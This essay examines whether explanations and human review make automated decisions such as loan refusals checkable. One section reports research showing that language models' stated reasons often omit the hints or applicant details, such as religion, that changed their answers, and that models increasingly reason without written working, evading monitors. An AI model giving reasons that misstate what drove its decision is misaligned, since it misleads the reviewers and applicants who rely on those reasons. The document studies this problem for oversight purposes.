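The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, for which the OCC (2026) has since written a separate framework for its examiners. The April guidance still covers ordinary credit scoring models.

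If the lender's file is complete and up to date, the officer can truthfully say that independent experts examined the model, that about 14% of past applicants with this score defaulted, and that the lender is using the model for its intended purpose. If the model is readable, the officer can also give the exact sum that produced the score. The file doesn't show that the missed payment happened or that this applicant would default.

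Validators are supposed to record a model's limitations, and that record can still raise a doubt about this case. If they noted that the training data included few people with credit histories as short as this applicant's, the officer has a specific reason to look for other evidence before signing the refusal.

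## Can a language model's stated reasons be taken as its reasons?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now recommend decisions. A lender can give one an application and a credit policy and get back a recommendation to refuse the loan, along with a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph may not describe what produced the recommendation, even though it looks like the plain-language account of the case that the loan officer has been missing.

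### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given all the text so far, then picks one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then adjust it towards answers that people or automated checks rate highly. Both stages favour reasons that sound right for the case, without requiring them to match the calculation behind the recommendation.

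If a model writes "refuse" before its reasons, those reasons can't have influenced the decision. They are the kind of text that tends to follow a refusal. Many models instead write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text does influence the decision, because the model works from everything written so far. But the model also works from the application, and a detail there can affect the decision or bias the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

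SHAP and similar methods at least run the model on altered records before attributing a decision to a factor. A language model's written rationale involves no such test, so someone has to check it separately.

### Changing something that should not matter

Researchers add something to a case that ought to make no difference, see whether the answer changes, and then look for the addition in the stated reasons. The usual measure is

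acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasons acknowledge the addition ÷ all changed answers

A rate of 25% means that for three out of four changed answers, the stated reasons didn't mention the addition that changed the answer. The rate doesn't measure how often the addition changed an answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to questions, such as the answer a supposed expert preferred. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, by putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer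 than the faithful ones, so a reviewer shouldn't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 answers that hints influenced, the models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's acknowledgement rate better than model size did.

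A loan officer may see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the chains of thought are longer, so a keyword is more likely to appear in them. Measurement is a problem for all of this research, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

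### The same test on loan applications

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks closer to a lender's work than exam questions with planted hints. The tasks were hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model proposed features that might sway a decision and, for each one, wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. The researchers reported a feature if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in its reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

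Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, without citing religion in either decision. It explained the refusal by calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and the approval by saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all the applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

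Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often, but their stated reasons didn't mention it. Two also approved applications written in a formal tone more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These effects are small, and the models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The rewritten applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check discarded 42% of the proposed features. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so one changed decision doesn't prove that religion decided that case. The imbalance across thousands of applications is stronger evidence.

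When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain features, their method detected 85% of the hidden preferences. The method can only find features that a person or a model has proposed for testing, so a lender that runs it and finds nothing still doesn't know that the model's stated reasons are complete.

Developers can use the same comparison in training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies it to two small models and tests them on unfamiliar subjects. These tests matter because a model could learn to mention planted phrases without reporting other influences on its answers any more reliably.

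*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes the institute's tests. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Lending differs from mathematics, but a routine loan file may well need less work than these problems.

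### A true reason can still be bad advice

Sometimes a system of fixed rules refuses a request, and the language model only writes the explanation. This should be the easy case, because the true reasons are known exactly.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in, either of which alone bars admission under the rules. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

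Arunkumar V therefore asks whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could reverse the decision, with the request itself staying the same. A reason, in this test, is a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, like an anchor with no exceptions. The explanation passes if

cited facts ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

An explanation must include at least one changeable fact from every reason. The housing family's case has two reasons, assets and home, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses the second. In the invented lender's case, the refusal required both a short history and a missed payment. Together they form one reason, so an explanation that cites either fact passes.

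The study covers seven rule systems. Four control access to documents, code or computing resources, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. Arunkumar V worked out every possible case for simplified versions of these rules. Of the combinations of facts that lead to refusal, 70% for food assistance and 96% for public housing involve at least two reasons. Real applicants may have fewer reasons against them, because this count weights every combination equally. In six of the seven systems, almost no case with several reasons had one that would pass the test on its own.

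Twenty language models then explained a sample of refusals, and Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations in all. By default, each model saw the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. These are the results for refusals with several reasons:

| Models | Examples | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 smaller open models | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B | 23–70% |
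| 4 larger open models | Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B | 44–97% |
| 4 open models with more reasoning before the answer | Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b | 89–99%, up from 40–77% |
| 5 leading commercial models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |

The best models have nearly solved the simpler cases. When there were four or more separate reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%, and the weakest scored 76%.

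Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the failures. On refusals with several reasons, a measure of whether the explanation named a real reason had an AUC of 0.49 for identifying the explanations that passed, which is no better than guessing. Language models asked to judge whether the reasons were correct did little better, and gave high marks to at least 84% of explanations. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. An agency that uses a model to check its letters should therefore ask it whether acting on the explanation would work, after testing how accurately the model answers that question.

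Simply asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference in the three smaller models that Arunkumar V tried it on. Those three did best, averaging 95%, when the rule system supplied all the reasons and the models only had to put them into words. Withholding the rules lowered Gemma-4-31B's pass rate from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

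Even these figures are generous, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would alter the decision, even if it doesn't name that change. When the three smaller models told people what to change, following the advice exactly as written altered the decision for only 17% to 21% of explanations. Another language model identified the facts each explanation cited, which could introduce errors, but it agreed with a person on 95% of a sample of 200.

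### Extracting reasons instead of asking for them

A model's own account of its reasons may be unfaithful, so engineers can instead look for the parts of a document that affect its output. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) does this for LEGAL-BERT, a model that classifies documents and doesn't write reasons. The model predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR, picked out fragments of each case that supported its prediction.

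One legal expert selected the passages that mattered in ten cases about either fair trials or private and family life. A second expert then judged whether these passages, and the fragments extracted by ISR and MaRC, supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. ISR's fragments failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many fragments were unreadable, such as "stated that, based" or a string of case numbers.

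Yet MaRC scored best of all the methods on two standard measures of faithfulness, which test how well the model's prediction holds up when it is given only the fragments and how far its confidence falls when they are removed. Text can therefore be good evidence of what influences a model and still be useless as a legal reason. Ten cases judged by one expert can't show how often this happens. The broken fragments also reflect the extraction methods as much as the model, which may have relied on sensible facts that the software cut off mid-sentence.

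In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to produce readable reasons that someone can also check. They studied two language models that filter harmful requests. For each decision, another model proposes reasons for and against calling the request harmful. When one filter wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, the reason for was the mention of cutting off heads, and the reason against was the culinary context. LIME identifies the words that influenced the filter, and a further model discards any reason those words don't support. The remaining reasons are written in the form "harmful because of X, despite Y". The software then merges similar reasons from many decisions into a short set of general rules, checking at each step that the broader wording still covers the original reasons.

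Because the rules make predictions, a developer can compare them with the filter's. They agreed on 57% to 98% of cases, depending on the filter and the dataset. Agreement was highest on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a rule that flagged everything would also do well. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, agreement was 74% for one filter and 60% for the other. The local checks also have LIME's weaknesses and depend on another language model's judgement.

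Gajcin et al. showed the rules to nine colleagues and a rival method's rules to nine others. Both groups then predicted the filter's decisions on ten requests. The first group was right 60% of the time and the second 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Checking the argument instead of the model

A reviewer may not need to know why the model reached its decision. An agency can require the model to write an argument that someone else can check, citing each fact's place in the file and the exact provision for each rule. For the housing family, the officer checks the bank statements, reads the rule that net assets above $100,000 bar admission, and confirms that no exception applies. The refusal is then correct even if the model was responding to the family's surname. In Babic and colleagues' terms, the officer has a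 normative reason for the refusal, regardless of the model's motivating reason.

Software can do part of this checking. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer followed from the translation. The officer still has to check the translation, for example whether the model was right to treat the family's home as suitable to live in. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can put into symbols. Arunkumar V likewise concludes that agencies should build explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules themselves.

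How much the officer must check depends on the outcome. One valid bar justifies refusing the housing family. To approve another family, the officer must confirm that no bar applies, so an argument that cites only favourable facts is not enough. A refusal letter should list every bar that applies, or the family may fix one, apply again and be refused because of another.

Checking cases one at a time can miss uneven treatment. Suppose a model searches some applicants' files harder for grounds to refuse them and overlooks the same grounds in other files. Every refusal it recommends could still rest on a true fact and a real rule. To detect the uneven treatment, the agency would have to check approvals as well, or run paired comparisons like those of Arcuschin and colleagues.

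This approach suits decisions that written rules settle, such as eligibility for student aid or permission to open a document. It works less well when a rule calls for judgement, as the right to respect for private life does. A lawyer can still test the argument, but two competent lawyers may disagree about it.

A loan officer cannot verify a risk prediction by checking a language model's stated reasons. For the applicant who scored 14%, the model could cite both problems on the credit record and the lender's 10% cutoff, and the officer could confirm all three. But no rule leads from those two problems to 14%. That figure comes from what happened to past borrowers, and only evidence about past borrowers can support it. A short history and a missed payment do indicate higher risk, but that would also be true if the right figure were 8%.

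Claude Sonnet 4's rationales for its two loan decisions cited the same debt-to-income ratio, but neither specified how much the ratio should count. An officer could have confirmed that the ratio was correct in both without learning which decision to accept. If the lender set a maximum ratio, the officer could check which decision followed the rule. The lender would then need evidence that borrowers above the maximum default too often.

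## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

A loan officer might see a list of reasons, a counterfactual, a readable scorecard or a paragraph from a language model. People who recommend these explanations usually hope they will help the officer approve the model's right outputs and stop its wrong ones. Over the past decade, researchers have tested whether they do, using home buyers' questions, medical images, law exams and real casework.

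### What counts as catching a mistake

Many studies measure whether explanations make people trust a model more or agree with it more often. Trust and agreement can both rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Agreement with the model | Correct final decisions |
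|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 800 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Reviews without explanations | 760 | 80 | 88% | 84% |
| Reviews with explanations | 780 | 50 | 93% | 83% |

In this invented example, the explanations lead the reviewer to accept 20 more correct recommendations and 30 more wrong ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. They call it complementary performance when a person and a model do better together than either would alone.

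A study can't detect overreliance if its model never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so explanations that made people agree with any advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same benefit.

Mistakes are harder to identify in lending. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applicants whom a model rates as unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, a reviewer who accepted the model's advice on both was right once and wrong once. Fok and Weld would instead judge the reviewer's strategy, which is sound if it relies on whoever is more likely to be right, the reviewer or the model. By that standard, an officer who knows nothing beyond the file can reasonably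 accept the refusal of the applicant who scored 14%, even though that applicant would probably have repaid. Most experiments avoid this difficulty by using questions with known answers.

### Seeing inside a simple model

Rudin argued that people who can read a model will notice what it leaves out and allow for it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four relevant experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

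In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it didn't account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, and people who had no model gave lower estimates than either group. The simple formula helped people predict the model's prices, but it didn't lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where copying it would have improved their estimates. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had much the same results.

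The other two experiments suggest why. In one, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's errors. In the other, half the participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the price more, and the formula made no significant difference among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula had given people too much to look at.

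The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee regardless of performance, so professionals with more at stake might read a formula more carefully. Even so, a note that few past borrowers had such a short credit history may help a loan officer more than the full list of points.

### Reasons that persuade whether or not the answer is right

Several early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but the model in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone detected them 87% of the time. Anything that made people defer to the model would have raised their score, and using the model without them would have been more accurate still.

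Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, screened out those who failed a short test, and kept about 100 for each condition. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation and how confident it was, and some of those also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME or a person had picked out as influential. For the exam, it was a short written argument.

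On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the exam, reasons for the recommended answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

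Better explanations didn't solve the problem. People wrote all the exam arguments, adapting those for correct answers from a prep book and writing equally polished ones for the wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues also added evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

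The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about those, people who saw highlights for its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes there were ones people rarely made on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and began to rely on the model less.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without a model and six with one. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

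Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave anyone aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Its heatmaps should have been a fairly obvious warning, because they highlighted bones instead of the lungs, and low bone density is a sign of age.

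| Model | Heatmap shown? | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary | Yes | +4.4 points |
| Biased | No | −11.3 points |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost because of the biased models, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, but even a gain of 7.2 points would undo less than two-thirds of the harm. The study also used case descriptions in a survey, whereas a clinician at a bedside could have ordered another test.

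Smaller medical studies suggest the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

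*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing psychiatric treatments. Clinicians who received recommendations with brief justifications did about as well overall as clinicians who received no recommendations, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the system disagreed with a panel of experts, the clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who didn't.

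### Written reasons from a language model

Language models have made it easy to attach a fluent rationale to every recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how these rationales affect experienced evaluators in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI system's recommendations, and a third saw both the recommendations and the system's written reasons.

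Evaluators with AI support were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group that worked alone, so some of this agreement was good judgement. But adding written rationales increased compliance without further improving the decisions. Evaluators were swayed by how persuasive a rationale was and whether it was consistent across the criteria. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

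Experience may not protect against this. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report from the same project, found that the rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. The trade publication iStart reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that AI recommendations persuaded evaluators to go against an expert panel's verdicts. Expert panels can also be wrong about young companies, so disagreeing with one is weaker evidence of error than a wrong diagnosis or exam answer.

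The experiment extends the results of Bansal and colleagues from online workers doing short tasks to experienced people doing realistic work, and from human-written arguments to AI-written ones. A loan officer who reads a coherent paragraph explaining each refusal is in a similar position, and the paragraph may not describe what produced the recommendation.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

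Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations do help in some conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking a model against the benefit of being right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the model's answer.

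In one experiment, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no difference in small mazes, because people could easily find the exit themselves, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

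Other versions of the experiment changed the cost and the benefit of checking:

- Some people got the route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation, although the words contained the same information as the highlighting.
- For 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong answer.
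- Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

These results suggest that overreliance is partly a response to working conditions and not just a flaw in how people think. An officer with two minutes per file has good reason to skip an explanation that takes ten minutes to check. But the mazes were an unusually favourable test, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. When LIME or SHAP explains a wrong credit score, no visible mark shows the reviewer that it is wrong.

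### When reviewers know something the model doesn't

Reviewers can also catch mistakes without any explanation. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model scores each report from 1 to 20 without giving reasons. Screeners also hear the call and can look up the family's records. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the system labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

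After the launch in August 2016, the county discovered that a technical fault had given the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values, so some screeners had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and compared the corrected scores with the screeners' decisions.

When a report showed a score of 11 to 15, screeners sent it to investigation nearly 60% of the time if its true score was higher, and about 30% of the time otherwise. Follow-up visits suggest that they chose well, since more than half of the reports they sent on whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Screeners' decisions followed the model's scores more closely after the launch than before, so they had not simply ignored it.

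De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still see the correct values in the original records and had learned the job before they started using the model. The team is unsure whether explanations would have helped. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the incorrect zeros, or discouraged screeners from opening the records.

"Wrong" here means different from the score the model should have given. The study shows that screeners could correct for bad data, but it doesn't show that they could improve on the model when its data was right. Outside information may also explain why the admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues were not detectably influenced by which model's score they saw.

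### The verification account

Fok and Weld account for this mixed record by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the answer is correct. A route through a maze does this, as does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review don't, because a review can praise the special effects and still conclude that the film was terrible.

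They compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. Suppose a person is right a share h of the time and the model a share m, and the person can always tell when the model is right. If they solve the remaining cases themselves, their combined accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × h

Even a poor model is useful if its answers are easy to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the person is 80% accurate and the model only 10%. If the person accepts the model's answer when a check shows it is right and otherwise answers alone, their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Without a way to check, the person would do best to ignore the model.

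Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's recommendation. In all five cases where it did, people and the model together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, two of them tasks studied by Bansal and colleagues, and in those three the model's recommendation and confidence had the same effect without the explanation. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves when the results were already known, so later experiments are a fairer test.

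The two later studies described above fit the account well. A heatmap can show that a model relies on bones in the image, but not whether the patient has pneumonia, so the clinician has to start the diagnosis again. A model can also be right for a bad reason, such as the patient's age, since many 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. Lane and colleagues' evaluators had even less to check, because nothing in a paragraph about a new venture proves that it will fail.

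Some earlier results show that this account needs refining. An explanation has to make checking much easier than doing the task unaided. Anyone could have verified the written maze routes by tracing them, yet they didn't help, and the highlighted routes in medium mazes had no clear benefit. The book reviews are harder to reconcile with the account, because highlighted words seem to have helped there without letting people verify anything. Fok and Weld allow that an explanation can expose an error so glaring that people stop trusting the model, but they expect this to be rare. The child-welfare screeners used families' records to verify scores without an explanation. They needed evidence about the case, and an explanation is only one possible source of it.

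The account also implies that an explanation must match the question the reviewer has to answer. Fok and Weld predict that if people have to say which of three exits is closest, showing them the route to one won't help, but showing them the shortest route to each will. Approving a benefit claim likewise takes evidence on everything that could disqualify the claimant.

On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than whether the explanation points to evidence that settles it.

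The account is discouraging for loan refusals because, as Fok and Weld note, chance limits what any explanation can do when the answer lies in the future. An explanation can still make the facts behind the score quicker to check. If it links to the bank's record of a missed payment, checking might take a minute instead of an hour. If it lists the missed payment without the record, the officer still has to do nearly all of the checking.

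### What override rates can and cannot show

Organisations often cite their override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or refuse, as evidence that people are really in control. The rate combines two very different things:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that reviewers reject) + (share that are right × share of those that reviewers reject)

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 50 outputs, all of them wrong, has an override rate of 5%. A reviewer who overrides 50 at random has the same rate, but would catch about five errors and overturn about 45 correct outputs.

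In the Allegheny study of a system in use, screeners investigated 66% of the reports that the system had labelled mandatory. They overrode the label on the other 34%, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Screeners were therefore not accepting the label automatically, but the override rate doesn't show whether their decisions were sensible. When the technical fault had produced a wrong label, screeners overrode it 43% of the time. They were better than chance at finding the wrong labels, but they still investigated 57% of those reports.

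That 57% is not purely an error rate, because the score estimates a family's long-term risk, while a screener also has to consider what the caller described. A screener may accept the score and still close the report, or doubt the score and still investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement with a recommendation as a measure of trust in it.

An override rate of zero is more informative. Barot describes German bank staff who never contested the scores they received from the credit agency SCHUFA, which led the European Union's top court to treat the score itself as the decision. If any of those scores were wrong, the staff caught none of them. A very high override rate is not reassuring either. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Barot also describes, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes switched to human forecasts, even when those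 had up to twice the algorithm's error rate.

Low override rates become harder to interpret as models improve. If one output in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends about 33 hours for each error found. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that it costs more to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. An override rate of 0.5% might come from a reviewer who catches every error or from one who overrides an occasional file to look diligent.

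An organisation can learn more from the override rate by comparing it with other rates. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, which reports the views of a panel of experts, recommends comparing how often people reject outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing. An organisation can also compare the override rate with the model's known error rate. If testing found errors in 8% of files and officers override 1%, at least seven in every eight errors are getting through, assuming the new files are similar. An override rate of 8% wouldn't show that officers are catching the errors, because they may be overriding the wrong files.

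A more direct method is to give reviewers some cases with known errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did. If officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 28% and 54%. The lender would also need to include cases without errors, to see how many of those the officers reject.

None of this works for the prediction itself, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It does learn whether applicants repay when officers override a refusal. If officers approve 100 applicants with a predicted default risk of 14% and only five default, instead of the expected 14, the officers are probably picking out safer borrowers. The lender still can't tell how many equally safe applicants the officers didn't approve.

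## What must a reviewer know for the approval to count?

A loan officer's signature on a refusal adds something to the model's output only if the officer could have found a reason to decide differently and could have acted on it. The score alone won't supply that reason. The officer needs answers to six questions:

- Are the facts that the model used correct?
- Did the lender test the model on enough people like this applicant?
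- How often do such people default, and would equally accurate models make the same recommendation?
- Which facts drove the score?
- What relevant facts did the model never see?
- Does the officer have the time and authority to decide otherwise?

### Checking the applicant who scored 14%

The officer can start with the facts that drove the score, because they show which records to check. Since the refusal depends on the applicant having both problems, an error in either record would reverse it. The officer might find any of the following:

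| Finding | What it means for the refusal |
|---|---|
| The missed payment never happened | The score falls to 6%, so the officer should approve |
| The file leaves out an old account, so the history isn't short | The score falls to 8%, so the officer should approve |
| 84 of 600 similar past borrowers defaulted | Their long-run default rate is probably between 11% and 17%, which supports refusal |
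| 7 of 50 similar past borrowers defaulted | The range is about 7% to 26%, so the evidence for refusal is weak |
| 88 of 200 equally accurate models would approve | The case needs a closer look |
| The applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job | The officer should approve if the job cuts the risk by more than about a quarter |

In both groups of past borrowers, 14% defaulted, but only the larger group gives a range that lies entirely above the 10% cutoff. An explanation of the score wouldn't reveal this difference. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that explanation tools mostly describe a model's routine behaviour, so they may not show that a case is too unusual for the model. The EDPS wants systems to attach a confidence score to each output and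 to pass some cases to a person, such as a benefit claim with conflicting income records. It also warns that systems are often poor at detecting cases they can't handle well, so a high confidence score is not enough to show that a case is ordinary.

The last row of the table concerns a fact that was missing from the model's input. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives simpler examples in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide to designing human review. A misplaced comma can make a payment look large enough to suggest fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer would quickly understand either case. The regulator wants reviewers to be free to consider facts that nobody listed in advance. It also wants limits on that freedom, because reviewers have their own biases and a request for more information can be a burden.

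If the lender kept a record of earlier applicants whom officers approved because of a new job, that record would be the best evidence of how much a new job reduces the risk.

### Time and authority

These checks cost money, and the lender gains little from them. Suppose one in 20 recorded missed payments is a mistake. Correcting the mistake turns a refusal into a loan with a 6% risk, which earns the lender $40 on average. Checking the record is therefore worth about $2 per applicant to the lender, which pays for four minutes of an officer's time at $30 an hour. This calculation leaves out the harm a wrongful refusal does to the applicant, so a lender that sets review times by its own profit will check too little.

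The Dutch regulator says the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision, so it sets no minimum. It suggests asking how many cases reviewers handle each day and whether they have a quota. The EDPS adds that recognising what an image shows takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Likewise, confirming a date on a credit record is quicker than deciding how much a new job should count.

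Reviewers may also have formal authority but little ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The Dutch regulator describes a manager who sees that an alert about poor performance refers to the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system.

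### What the reviewer is trying to achieve

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to prevent harm to the people affected. The six questions cover the first three conditions but not the reviewer's intentions.

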